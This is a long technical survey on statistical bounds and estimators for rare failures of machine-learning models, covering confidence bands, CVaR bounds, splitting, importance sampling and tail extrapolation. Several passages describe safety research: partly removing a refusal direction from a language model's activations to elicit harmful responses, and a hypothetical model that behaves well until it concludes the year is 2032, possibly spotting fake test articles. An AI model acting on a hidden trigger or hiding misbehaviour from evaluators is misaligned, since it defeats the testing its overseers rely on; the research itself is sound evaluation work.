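In the middle of the distribution, the Berk–Jones band is wider than the DKW band by a factor that grows very slowly with the sample size. Dümbgen and Wellner show that the Berk–Jones width there is of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for DKW. The double logarithm comes from the tails, but the method applies the same error level everywhere, so the band is wider in the middle too.

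Their own band confines this cost to the tails. It starts from the form of the Berk–Jones statistic that uses the KL divergence. The original band contains every $F$ with

$$n\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat F(t)\,\|\,F(t)\big) \le \kappa \quad\text{for all } t,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant chosen to give the required confidence. Dümbgen and Wellner replace the right-hand side with $\kappa' + C_\nu$, where $\kappa'$ is a new constant and the allowance $C_\nu$ depends on the position in the distribution. At failure rate $u$ it is

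$$C_\nu(u) = C(u) + \nu\ln\big(1+C(u)^2\big), \qquad C(u) = \ln\ln\frac{e}{4u(1-u)},$$

with $\nu$ above 3/4 (they use $\nu = 1$ in their examples). When $\hat F(t)$ and $F(t)$ differ, the band uses the smallest allowance between them. The allowance is zero at $u = 1/2$ and 3.9 at $u = 0.0001$. It grows just fast enough to keep the whole supremum finite as $n$ increases, so $\kappa'$ doesn't need to grow with the sample.

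The band's width is then at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ everywhere, and in the extreme tails it matches that of the Berk–Jones band for large $n$. Under the Brownian-bridge approximation, the two-sided Dümbgen–Wellner band in the running example is about 8% wider than the DKW band at the median, and the Berk–Jones band is about 17% wider. Either increase is acceptable if the rare failures matter.

Some of the large-sample theory is misleading at realistic sample sizes. Dümbgen and Wellner prove that the error budget $\delta$ eventually stops affecting the width in the tails, because $\ln\ln n$ comes to dominate $\ln(1/\delta)$ as $n$ grows. But for $\delta = 0.001$, the two terms are not equal until $n = e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$ samples, so in any actual robustness test the error budget affects the width more than $\ln\ln n$ does.

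The same paper shows how low such a band can go. Suppose the band's height depends only on how many samples fail, as it does for every band here, and let $b_0$ be its height where none fail. Take any continuous distribution of margins and move a share $q$ of it far below everything else. A sample of $n$ misses this share with probability $(1-q)^n$. If $b_0$ is below $q$, the band is then false, so a valid band needs $(1-q)^n \le \delta$ for every $q$ above $b_0$. Hence

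$$b_0 \ge 1 - \delta^{1/n},$$

which is the Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures. The Berk–Jones band is already within a factor of two of this limit.

### When one score cannot order the failures

These bands rely on a single score that sorts all inputs. A tester may instead want to consider many overlapping kinds of failure, such as every combination of limits on speed and distance. *Relative-deviation* bounds handle such collections by dividing the gap by the square root of the true probability. In a standard form of the bound by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every event $A$ in the collection satisfies

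$$\frac{\Pr(A) - \hat{\Pr}(A)}{\sqrt{\Pr(A)}} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4S/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat{\Pr}(A)$ is the observed frequency and $S$ is the largest number of ways in which the collection can divide $2n$ points.

For simple thresholds, $S = 2n+1$, and the bound for zero failures in the running example is 0.00082. This is weaker than both Reeve bounds in the table, but a seventh of the DKW bound. *Uniform concentration bounds for frequencies of rare events* (Lhaut, Sabourin and Segers, 2022) derives bounds of this type with explicit constants for collections that lie inside a region of low probability.

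### Bounding a predictor's worst losses

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Berk–Jones band to machine learning to bound the quantiles of a predictor's loss. As with DKW, the same band also bounds the mean and the CVaR.

The main experiment uses a network that detects which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. The network reports every kind whose score exceeds a cutoff. The loss, which lies between 0 and 1, combines missed objects with false detections. Each of 1,000 trials uses 500 photographs to choose among 500 cutoffs and compute the guarantee, and another 1,500 to measure the actual loss. The total allowed failure probability is 5%, so a union bound over the cutoffs leaves $\delta = 0.0001$ for each.

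The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band has a fixed width, like the DKW band. The order-statistic method uses a union bound over a grid when there are several quantiles. For each quantity, the method uses the cutoff with the lowest guarantee.

| Guaranteed loss | 90% quantile | Average of 85–95% quantiles | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.287 | 0.581 | 0.971 |
| Order statistics | 0.166 | 0.189 | 0.454 |
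| Berk–Jones | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.453 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | – | 0.182 | 0.419 |

The actual average loss in the worst 10% was between 0.21 and 0.23, so a guarantee of 0.971 is practically useless. The guarantee is this loose because the DKW margin is fixed. With 500 samples and $\delta = 0.0001$, the margin is 0.096, so the bound assigns the maximum loss of 1 to 96% of the worst tenth.

The order-statistic bound is best for the 90% quantile alone, as we'd expect when the tester fixes one quantile in advance. For the worst 10%, a grid of 50 quantiles does as well as the full Berk–Jones band.

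Snell and colleagues introduced the truncated Berk–Jones band, which drops the order statistics that don't affect the quantiles of interest and allocates the whole allowed error probability to the others. In the experiment, this lowered the guarantee for the worst 10% from 0.453 to 0.419.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band gave an upper bound of 0.142 on the mean, and the Berk–Jones band gave 0.088. A method designed for means gave 0.055, close to the actual mean of 0.048, so a tester who only needs the mean should use such a method instead of a band.

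### A band is conservative for a single quantity

Snell and colleagues also tested both bands on CIFAR-100 images with one fixed predictor and $\delta = 0.05$. The true distribution crossed the Berk–Jones band in 2.0% of trials and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band in 3.1%, but the bound on the average of the 60–90% quantiles held in every trial with both bands. The bound on an average can hold even when the band is wrong at some threshold, so a tester who uses the band for just one average gets more confidence than requested and a looser bound.

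Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, make this objection to both DKW and Berk–Jones. They aim to limit the toxicity of a language model's responses without retraining the model. An automatic scorer rates each response, and the system only uses responses that score below a cutoff. The cutoff has to keep the CVaR of *human* toxicity ratings below a chosen target, even though the scorer may disagree with people.

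The method uses prompts with human ratings to compute an upper bound on the CVaR for each candidate cutoff. It starts with the strictest cutoff and relaxes it while the bound stays below the target. A looser bound stops this process earlier, so the system has to generate more responses before one is acceptable.

Their alternative is an *L-statistic*, a weighted sum of the sorted ratings. For the CVaR of the worst share $c$, this is the average of the worst share $c$ of the sample. In large samples it is approximately normal, so the upper bound is the estimate plus

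$$z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \hat\sigma = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{sd}\big(\max(x_i, \hat t)\big),$$

where $z$ is the normal quantile for the error budget, $x_i$ are the ratings, $\hat t$ is the sample quantile above which the worst share begins, and sd is the standard deviation in the sample.

The experiment used 10,000 prompts and up to 32 responses to each from the small language model LLaMA 2 7B. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a version of it retrained on biased data served as the automatic scorer. Chen and colleagues set cutoffs at 95% confidence on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. All three methods kept the realized CVaR below the target. The L-statistic came closest to the target and needed the fewest responses, Berk–Jones was second, and DKW was the most conservative.

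The DKW margin explains much of why the gap widened as the worst share became smaller. With 6,000 prompts, the two-sided margin is 0.0175, which is 3.5% of the worst half of the ratings but 17.5% of the worst tenth.

The improvement depends on assumptions that the bands don't need. The theorem requires bounded ratings with a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many prompts. The paper's introduction claims finite-sample guarantees without assumptions about the data, which the theorem doesn't prove.

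I would be especially careful when a few extreme cases determine the CVaR. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 leads to a rating of 1 and all others to ratings very close to 0. The CVaR of the worst tenth is about 0.002. A sample of 6,000 prompts has a 30% chance of containing no extreme case, and both the estimate and its standard deviation are then almost zero. The reported bound is therefore false at least 30% of the time instead of 5%. The KL-based CVaR bound with a cutoff fixed in advance doesn't have this problem, because it is valid at every sample size.

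A confidence band does better when the quantity of interest depends on the whole shape of the tail. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* compares DKW and Dümbgen–Wellner bands for estimating the Tukey lambda distribution's shape parameter, which controls how heavy the tails are. The confidence interval includes only parameter values whose quantiles are compatible with the band at every sampled point. In simulations with 500 repetitions per setting, both bands achieved the intended 95% confidence, and the Dümbgen–Wellner intervals were consistently narrower.

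That comparison favours a band that narrows in the tails, because the most extreme sampled points largely determine the interval. I expect DKW to do slightly better for the median.

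## Failures too rare for plain sampling

The Clopper–Pearson bound also has a floor. It is far lower than the DKW floor, but no bound based only on the failure count can go much lower. A tester who wants to show that a model fails less than once in a billion inputs must therefore run billions of tests or use other information.

### The lowest possible bound

The lower limit for confidence bands applies to any rule that uses only the failure count. If the rule reports $b$ after $n$ passes, a model with $p$ above $b$ makes that bound false with probability $(1-p)^n$. This can't exceed $\delta$, so

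$$b \ge 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A sharper inequality can't lower this limit. Voráček's randomized bound can fall below it, but not often. At $\delta = 0.001$, any valid randomized rule can give a bound below half the limit in at most about 3% of samples without failures.

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta) = \ln 20$ is almost exactly 3, so $p$ is at most $3/n$ after $n$ tests without a failure. This is called the *rule of three*. For example, after 1,000 passes and no failures, $p$ is at most 0.3%. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is $6.9/n$.

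To certify a failure rate of at most one in a billion, a tester needs 3 billion samples with no failures for 95% confidence, or 6.9 billion for 99.9%. Testing 6.9 billion samples takes 88 days at the ImageNet speed used earlier. With the DKW inequality, the same bound at 99.9% confidence requires $3.5 \times 10^{18}$ samples, which would take about 120 million years.

Even 99.9% is arguably too little confidence for such a claim. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, consider a cautious user who assumes $p = 1$ whenever the guarantee is false. At 95% confidence, this user has to plan for a failure probability of about 5%, however small the certified number is. Ahn and colleagues recommend an error budget $\delta$ no larger than about $p$. This is practical because the number of passes required grows only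 with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Certifying a failure probability of one in a billion takes 20.7 billion passes with $\delta = 10^{-9}$, three times as many as with $\delta = 0.001$.

If $p$ is far below $1/n$, the observed failure rate is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a tester then can't use this rate to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. To do that, the tester needs more information than the number of failures among independent draws from $D$.

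### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Webb and colleagues also use the scores $s(x)$ of inputs that pass, in a method called *adaptive multilevel splitting*. It places levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$ between ordinary inputs and failures, and writes the failure probability as a product:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big[\,s(x) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\,\big].$$

Each factor is the probability of a common event, so a moderate sample can estimate it. The method starts with 10,000 random inputs and sets the first level at the score that the top tenth of them reach. It keeps only that tenth and copies those inputs until there are 10,000 again. Then it changes each copy in 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the level. It uses the top tenth of the new inputs to set the next level, and repeats the process until the level reaches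 zero.

Estimating a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ takes nine such levels and fewer than 100 million runs of the network. If the inputs at each level were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 9% of $p$. Plain sampling needs more than 100 billion runs for that accuracy.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 specified properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest violations, despite using 10 billion samples.

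A failing input found by splitting proves that the network can fail, but the value splitting gives for $p$ is only an estimate. This estimate is correct on average if the score has a continuous distribution and the sampling at each level is perfect. In practice the sampling is imperfect, because copies of the same survivor remain similar. If the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the algorithm stops and returns zero, which is not an upper bound on $p$ either.

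The method can badly underestimate the failure probability if the score doesn't change as inputs get closer to failure. Suppose a classifier fails whenever an image contains a certain small sticker, but a partial sticker has no effect on the score. The samples then move towards other, more gradual kinds of failure, and the estimate leaves out the failures caused by the sticker.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a version of splitting to language models. A failure here means that a particular *token* (a word or piece of a word) gets the highest logit, which happens with a probability between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. The paper also proposes a family of loss functions for comparing estimates of such probabilities, because underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates can raise false alarms. These losses measure accuracy where the true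 probability is known, but they don't guarantee that a new estimate is accurate.

### Sampling failures more often

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the change:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\right],$$

where $D(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ under the two distributions, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If $q$ produces a failing input 1,000 times as often as $D$ does, that failure counts as only 1/1,000.

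A good $q$ is hard to find. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly to inputs with many dimensions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gets a usable $q$ for language models by modifying the model. The paper fixes a prompt and estimates the probability that the model's randomly generated response is harmful, so $D$ is the distribution of responses to that prompt.

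They first showed that rare harmful responses are widespread. They gave five small, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the training, and a second model judged the responses. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

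To make harmful responses more common, Angell and colleagues compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less. They then brought the modified model closer to the original by blending the two models' next-token probabilities and switching to the original after a certain number of tokens. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

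With these changes, importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 responses, whereas a plain sample of 500 would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and it helped most when these behaviors were rare.

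The comparison excludes requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 plain samples, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below $10^{-4}$. Yet the paper reports much smaller estimates, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for a request to the model Phi-4, a probability too small to check by plain sampling. A reworded version of the same request had an estimated probability of 0.0015, so even a perfect estimate for one wording can be far from the probability for another.

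The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is correct on average over repeated experiments, but it isn't an upper confidence bound. Suppose half the probability of harm comes from responses that the modified model almost never gives. Nearly every sample misses these responses, so the estimate is typically about half the true value. The average is still correct because such a response occasionally appears and gets a very large weight.

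A guarantee would require $q$ to produce *every* failure at least $c$ times as often as $D$ does. If $n$ samples from $q$ then contained no failures, the failure probability under $D$ would be at most about $\ln(1/\delta)/(cn)$, which is $c$ times lower than the limit for plain sampling. But nobody can check this condition for every possible response. Blending in the original model ensures only a very small $c$. If each model has half the weight for each of the first 20 tokens, the blend could still produce some harmful responses about a million times less often than the original does.

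In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) construct a different $q$ by multiplying the probability of each text $x$ by $e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}$, where $\phi$ is the quantity of interest, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The scaling constant is $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}]$, the same moment generating function that Chernoff's method uses. To sample from $q$, they repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result.

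Their experiments estimate how often a very small model trained on children's stories writes hard-to-read text. The confidence intervals come from recomputing the estimate on resampled data. They are approximate and can't account for a kind of text that the sampling never reached.

### Extrapolating the tail

Another approach is to assume a mathematical shape for the tail, fit it to the most extreme samples and extend it to rarer events. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict how a language model will behave on many more prompts than they tested. They first find each prompt's *elicitation probability* $p_i$, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score

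$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i).$$

Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is approximately linear in $\psi$. They fit a line to the ten highest scores.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0006 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.0042. The corresponding scores are −2.0 and −1.7, so the score rises by 0.3 for each tenfold increase in rarity. For the top prompt in 100,000, the line predicts a score of −1.1, or an elicitation probability of about 0.05.

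The main experiment used generated prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. (Most of these probabilities were for one specific sentence, and many were extremely small.)

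The method's forecasts come with no guarantee. They were too low 34% of the time, and the paper leaves uncertainty estimates to future work. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Adversaries can violate this assumption by adapting their prompts to the model.

Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast from their own estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the others. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request ended up in both parts.

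Extrapolation helps more when the tester knows more about the tail. Ahn and colleagues calculate the sample size needed to estimate a tail probability to within 10% at 95% confidence. Plain sampling takes about $480/p$ samples, or 480 billion for $p = 10^{-9}$. If the tester knows that the score is normally distributed and knows its variance, the paper's formula gives about 29,000.

But the data may not show which shape is right. In one of their examples, a dataset has mean 10 and variance 2. A fitted normal distribution gives a probability of about $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$ that a value exceeds 16.3. A *generalized Pareto distribution*, the standard choice in extreme value theory for heavy tails, gives a probability about 1,000 times higher from the same data.

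Even choosing the correct shape may not reduce the number of samples needed. When the data followed a generalized Pareto distribution, fitting its parameters took more samples than plain sampling for probabilities of about $10^{-6}$ or larger. In another simulation, the tail only approximately had this shape. For a probability of about $10^{-6}$, more than a billion samples didn't bring the fitted estimate within 10% of the true value at any threshold tested. Plain sampling would need about 480 million samples to get that close.

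This is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, who use a different tail shape and accept much larger errors. They also forecast events beyond the range of the sample, where the observed rate is usually zero. But a tester who can draw enough samples to see a few dozen failures should count them and use a binomial bound instead of fitting a curve.

### Estimating from a network's internals

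All the methods so far rely on outputs from sampled inputs, so they can miss a failure that no sample comes near. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them and still behave well.

The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, wants to estimate the probability of such failures from the network's internal structure, without finding a failing input. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a failure that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If the features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, the failure probability is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$. No practical sample would be large enough to catch such a failure, but a modest one can measure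 how often each feature is active.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the 20 features were always active together, the failure probability would be 1% instead of $10^{-40}$. These methods therefore give estimates, and a confidence level for the individual features doesn't carry over to the product.

One proposed method approximates the activations in each layer by a multivariate normal distribution. It starts with the input distribution and calculates the mean and covariance after each layer in turn, up to the output. But a normal distribution that fits typical activations can be very inaccurate in the tails, which determine the failure probability.

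Hilton describes a test on language models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate the probability that a chosen token gets the highest logit, for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, in the computing time of about 100,000 model runs. The best method that used the model's internals splits each vector of final activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It combines the first part from any sample with the second part from any other, which turns 100,000 samples into 10 billion artificial ones.

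This method beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better than both. The Alignment Research Center has since focused on simpler networks. Its researchers conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that analyses the structure can estimate it at least as well, though someone may first have to point out the relevant structure.

So far the support for this comes from untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of simple layered networks with random weights, not the probability of a rare failure. Trained networks remain an open problem. According to the paper, analysing them will probably require access to the training process, because training creates structure that random weights don't have.

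## Choosing a bound for a given claim

The right bound depends on the claim, and one data set can support several kinds of claim. We use an invented evaluation below to compare the bounds on the same numbers.

A team tests a model on 20,000 independent random inputs, and a judge gives each result a severity score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). Before the test, the team defined a failure as a score of at least 0.8 and set the error budget $\delta$ to 0.05. The scores are evenly spaced within each range:

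| Severity | Tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 18,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1,900 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 96 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4 | 0.9 |

The model therefore failed four times, with scores of 0.825, 0.875, 0.925 and 0.975. The average severity is 0.0668. The worst tenth of the sample is everything above 0.1, and it averages 0.218.

### The failure rate at the planned threshold

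The team fixed the threshold of 0.8 in advance, so the four failures are an ordinary binomial count. The upper bounds on the failure probability are:

| Method | Upper bound | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.00046 | 2,185 |
| KL form of Chernoff | 0.00055 | 1,807 |
| One-sided DKW | 0.0089 | 113 |

All three are valid, and Clopper–Pearson is never the largest, so the team should use it.

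The textbook normal approximation gives a lower number, 0.00036, but a model with that failure probability would produce four or fewer failures about 15% of the time. Budde and colleagues explain that many common intervals for a probability, including the more careful Wilson interval, reach their stated confidence only on average over all possible values of $p$. A safety claim needs the stated confidence at the actual $p$, where these intervals may fall short.

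### A threshold picked afterwards

Suppose the team looks at the scores and decides to report the failure rate at 0.82 instead, where there are also four failures. If it listed 100 possible thresholds beforehand (0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), it can use Clopper–Pearson with an error budget of $0.05/100 = 0.0005$. The bound is then 0.0008, which is 1.7 times the bound for a single planned threshold.

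Without a list of thresholds, the team needs a confidence band that holds at every threshold. For four failures, the Berk–Jones band also gives roughly 0.0008, because its correction is about as large as the one for 100 listed thresholds. Reeve's explicit formula gives 0.0011 with $\beta = 1.03$ and 0.0025 with $\beta = 2$, while DKW still gives 0.0089. The team has to choose $\beta$ before the test, because trying several values and keeping the lowest bound would be another uncorrected search.

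Bands of this kind need more computation than DKW, but no special mathematics. For the Dümbgen–Wellner band, *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* recommends simulating many samples of uniform random numbers, calculating the band's test statistic for each, and using the appropriate quantile of those statistics as the critical value. The resulting band, like DKW, is valid for every distribution of scores.

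The same approach works for other choices made after seeing the data. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies it to models that return a set of possible answers, where the user chooses how often the set must contain the right one. A confidence band for the distribution function makes every such choice valid at once, and a narrower band gives smaller sets.

In this evaluation, the DKW band is narrower than the Berk–Jones band only for thresholds that between about 17% and 83% of inputs exceed.

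### The average and the worst tenth

To bound the average severity, the team can use the KL form, which accepts graded scores. For the CVaR of the worst tenth, it can combine the KL form with a cutoff fixed in advance, here 0.1. A band gives both bounds, along with the failure rate:

| Upper bound on | KL form or Clopper–Pearson, one claim only | The same, all three claims together | Berk–Jones band (approximate) | DKW band |
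|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at 0.8 | 0.00046 | 0.00054 | 0.0008 | 0.0089 |
| Average severity | 0.0712 | 0.0720 | 0.070 | 0.0755 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.24 | 0.295 |

The second column of numbers splits the error budget three ways, which the bands don't need.

The Berk–Jones band gives a slightly tighter upper bound on the average than the KL form does. The KL form uses only the average score, so it has to allow for every score being 0 or 1, which would make the sample average much noisier. The band uses the fact that most scores are close to 0.05. A method designed for averages would probably give a tighter bound than either.

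DKW bounds the average reasonably well but the CVaR less well, and the gap widens for smaller tails. For the worst 1% of cases, the sample average is 0.43. DKW gives an upper bound of 0.97, nearly the maximum score, while the KL form with a preset cutoff of 0.3 gives 0.49.

There is also a simple formula, which *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (2021) takes from work by Brown and by Thomas and Learned-Miller. For scores with a continuous distribution on $[a, b]$, the CVaR of the worst share $c$ is at most the sample value plus

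$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{cn}}.$$

This margin grows like $1/\sqrt c$ as the tail fraction $c$ shrinks, whereas the DKW margin can grow like $1/c$. The formula is worse than DKW for the worst 10% (0.319 against 0.295) but better for the worst 1% (0.75 against 0.97). The KL form with a preset cutoff is better than both here.

A band still has the advantage when the required figures change. Snell and colleagues give the example of an external auditor with new reporting requirements. Their guarantees remain valid after such a change, though they may be looser if the developer tuned the model for something else. In their object-detection experiment, the Berk–Jones guarantee for the worst tenth was 0.453 when they chose the model's cutoff to minimize that guarantee, and 0.472 when they chose it to minimize the guarantee for the average.

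CVaR notation differs between papers, which can cause errors. Snell and colleagues write $\beta$-CVaR for the average of the *highest* share $1-\beta$ of losses, so $\beta = 0.9$ means the worst tenth. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* writes $\mathrm{CVaR}_t$ for the average of the *lowest* share $t$ of rewards, so the worst tenth is $t = 0.1$. If a tester feeds losses into software that follows the second convention, the software will average the best cases.

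### A claim of one in a million

Four failures in 20,000 tests contradict the claim that the model fails at most once in a million inputs. If $p$ were $10^{-6}$, the probability of four or more failures would be about seven in a billion. The Clopper–Pearson *lower* bound on $p$ is 0.000068, or 68 times the claimed rate.

The team might instead make the claim about a more severe event, such as a score above 0.99, which never occurred in the test. The 20,000 tests don't contradict this claim, but they are too few to support it, because the upper bound they give is 0.00015, which is 150 times too high. The team would need about three million tests without such an event. It could also estimate the probability by multilevel splitting or importance sampling, but it should then report the result as an estimate, not a 95% guarantee.

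### Stopping the test early

All the bounds so far assume that the team fixed the sample size of 20,000 in advance. Someone who only wants to know whether $p$ is below a limit can often stop much sooner. Budde and colleagues recommend Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* for this.

Suppose the limit is 0.001 and the team hopes that the true rate is about 0.0002. After each test, it calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be with $p = 0.0002$ than with $p = 0.001$. This ratio starts at 1. Every pass multiplies it by about 1.0008, and every failure multiplies it by 0.2. The team certifies that $p$ is below 0.001 once the ratio reaches 20. If $p$ is 0.001 or more, no test raises the ratio on average, so the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%.

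If the model never fails, the team can stop after 3,743 tests. With a sample size fixed in advance, it would need 2,995, so being able to stop at any time requires 25% more tests in this case. With four failures, the ratio reaches 20 after at most 11,789 tests, well before the planned 20,000.

This test gives only a yes-or-no answer. If the team wants an upper bound that it can update as samples arrive, it needs a confidence sequence, such as one of Voráček's.

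Many programs implement early stopping incorrectly. Budde and colleagues surveyed statistical model checking tools and found that five of the eight that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a provably valid method by default. Of the ten that determine the number of runs from a precision set by the user, only two used a provably valid method by default, and both used an additive bound that needs more samples than necessary.

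### The choice in one table

If the event is fixed in advance, an exact binomial bound is enough, whether the event is rare or common. If the tester chooses the event after seeing the data, the bound must hold for every event the tester could have chosen. DKW works well for this when the event is common, but a band that narrows in the tails is better for rare events. A claim about the whole distribution also needs a band, and early stopping requires a method that is valid at every sample size.

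| Claim | Tool | Reason | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at one threshold fixed in advance | Clopper–Pearson | Uses the exact binomial tail | Using DKW, Hoeffding or a normal approximation |
| Average of graded scores with a known range | KL form, or a method designed for averages | Needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution | Treating the scores as a pass/fail count |
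| Rare failures, threshold chosen from a list of $M$ | Clopper–Pearson with $\delta/M$ | The bound grows only with $\ln M$ | Using the full $\delta$ for the chosen threshold |
| Rare failures, threshold chosen freely | Berk–Jones or another variance-adaptive band | Holds everywhere and narrows in the tails | Using DKW, which is valid but very loose |
| Common failures, threshold chosen freely | DKW | Narrow near the middle, with a simple formula | Using a bound for one fixed threshold |
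| Several summaries of one distribution | One band for all of them | No need to split $\delta$ | Reporting separate 95% bounds as if all held together with 95% confidence |
| Any claim with early stopping | Sequential test or confidence sequence | Valid at every sample size | Recomputing an ordinary interval until it looks good |
| Failure rate far below $3/n$ | More tests, or an estimate from another method | No bound based on the count alone can reliably go that low | Reading zero failures as a failure rate of zero |

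### Dependent samples

Choosing the right row of the table doesn't help if the data violate that row's assumptions. Suppose the 20,000 tests are 100 frames from each of 200 videos, and all four failures are in the same video. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the team has only 200 independent observations, each a video with some share of failing frames.

This share is a graded outcome between 0 and 1, so the team can apply the KL form with $n = 200$. The upper bound on the share of failing frames rises from 0.00046 to 0.016, a factor of 35, because fewer independent observations contain less information, and a sharper inequality can't replace what is missing.

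In *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) construct bands that hold at all thresholds and all sample sizes at once, even when each observation depends on the earlier ones in an arbitrary way. The margin at a threshold depends on how many observations were, when they arrived, closer to the threshold than every earlier one on the same side. This count equals the number of comparisons needed to find the threshold in a binary search tree built from the observations in order of arrival.

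If the scores in the invented evaluation arrive in random order, this happens about 13 times on average for the threshold of 0.8. The variance-adaptive band then gives an upper bound of about 0.0022, which is nearly three times the Berk–Jones bound but a quarter of the DKW bound.

However, this bound applies to a different quantity, the average, over the tests already run, of each test's failure probability *given the earlier results*. Once a frame has failed, the next frame in the same video is likely to fail too, and that high probability is included in the average. So the band describes these 200 videos in the order the team tested them, and doesn't bound the failure rate on new videos.

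Even this more modest target isn't always reachable. If someone keeps choosing inputs whose scores land in the current gap around the threshold, the band never becomes informative there. Hultberg and colleagues explain that under arbitrary dependence the observed distribution may never approach the running average at every threshold, so this isn't a defect of their method.

### A test distribution unlike deployment

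A team that tests on one distribution and deploys on another needs an assumption about how they differ. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives CVaR bounds from samples of a substitute distribution whose discrepancy from the real one is bounded.

In a simple version of this condition, the two distribution functions differ by at most $\eta$ at every threshold. The team then adds $\eta$ to any bound on a failure rate. With $\eta = 0.01$, the Clopper–Pearson bound rises from 0.00046 to 0.0105. For the worst tenth, the DKW bound rises from 0.295 to 0.38, because the team has to move an extra 1% of the scores to the maximum.

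To justify a smaller $\eta$, the team would need data from deployment, or a good argument about how much the inputs can change.

### A judge that misses failures

The bounds also assume the judge's scores are correct. If the judge detects only a share $r$ of true failures, the observed failure rate is at least $rp$ on average, so the team has to divide its upper bound by $r$.

The team can estimate $r$ by giving the judge some known failures. Suppose the judge detects 45 out of 50. If the error budget is split equally between the two estimates, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on $r$ is 0.78 and the upper bound on the observed failure rate is 0.00051. Dividing 0.00051 by 0.78 gives an upper bound of 0.00065 on the true failure rate.

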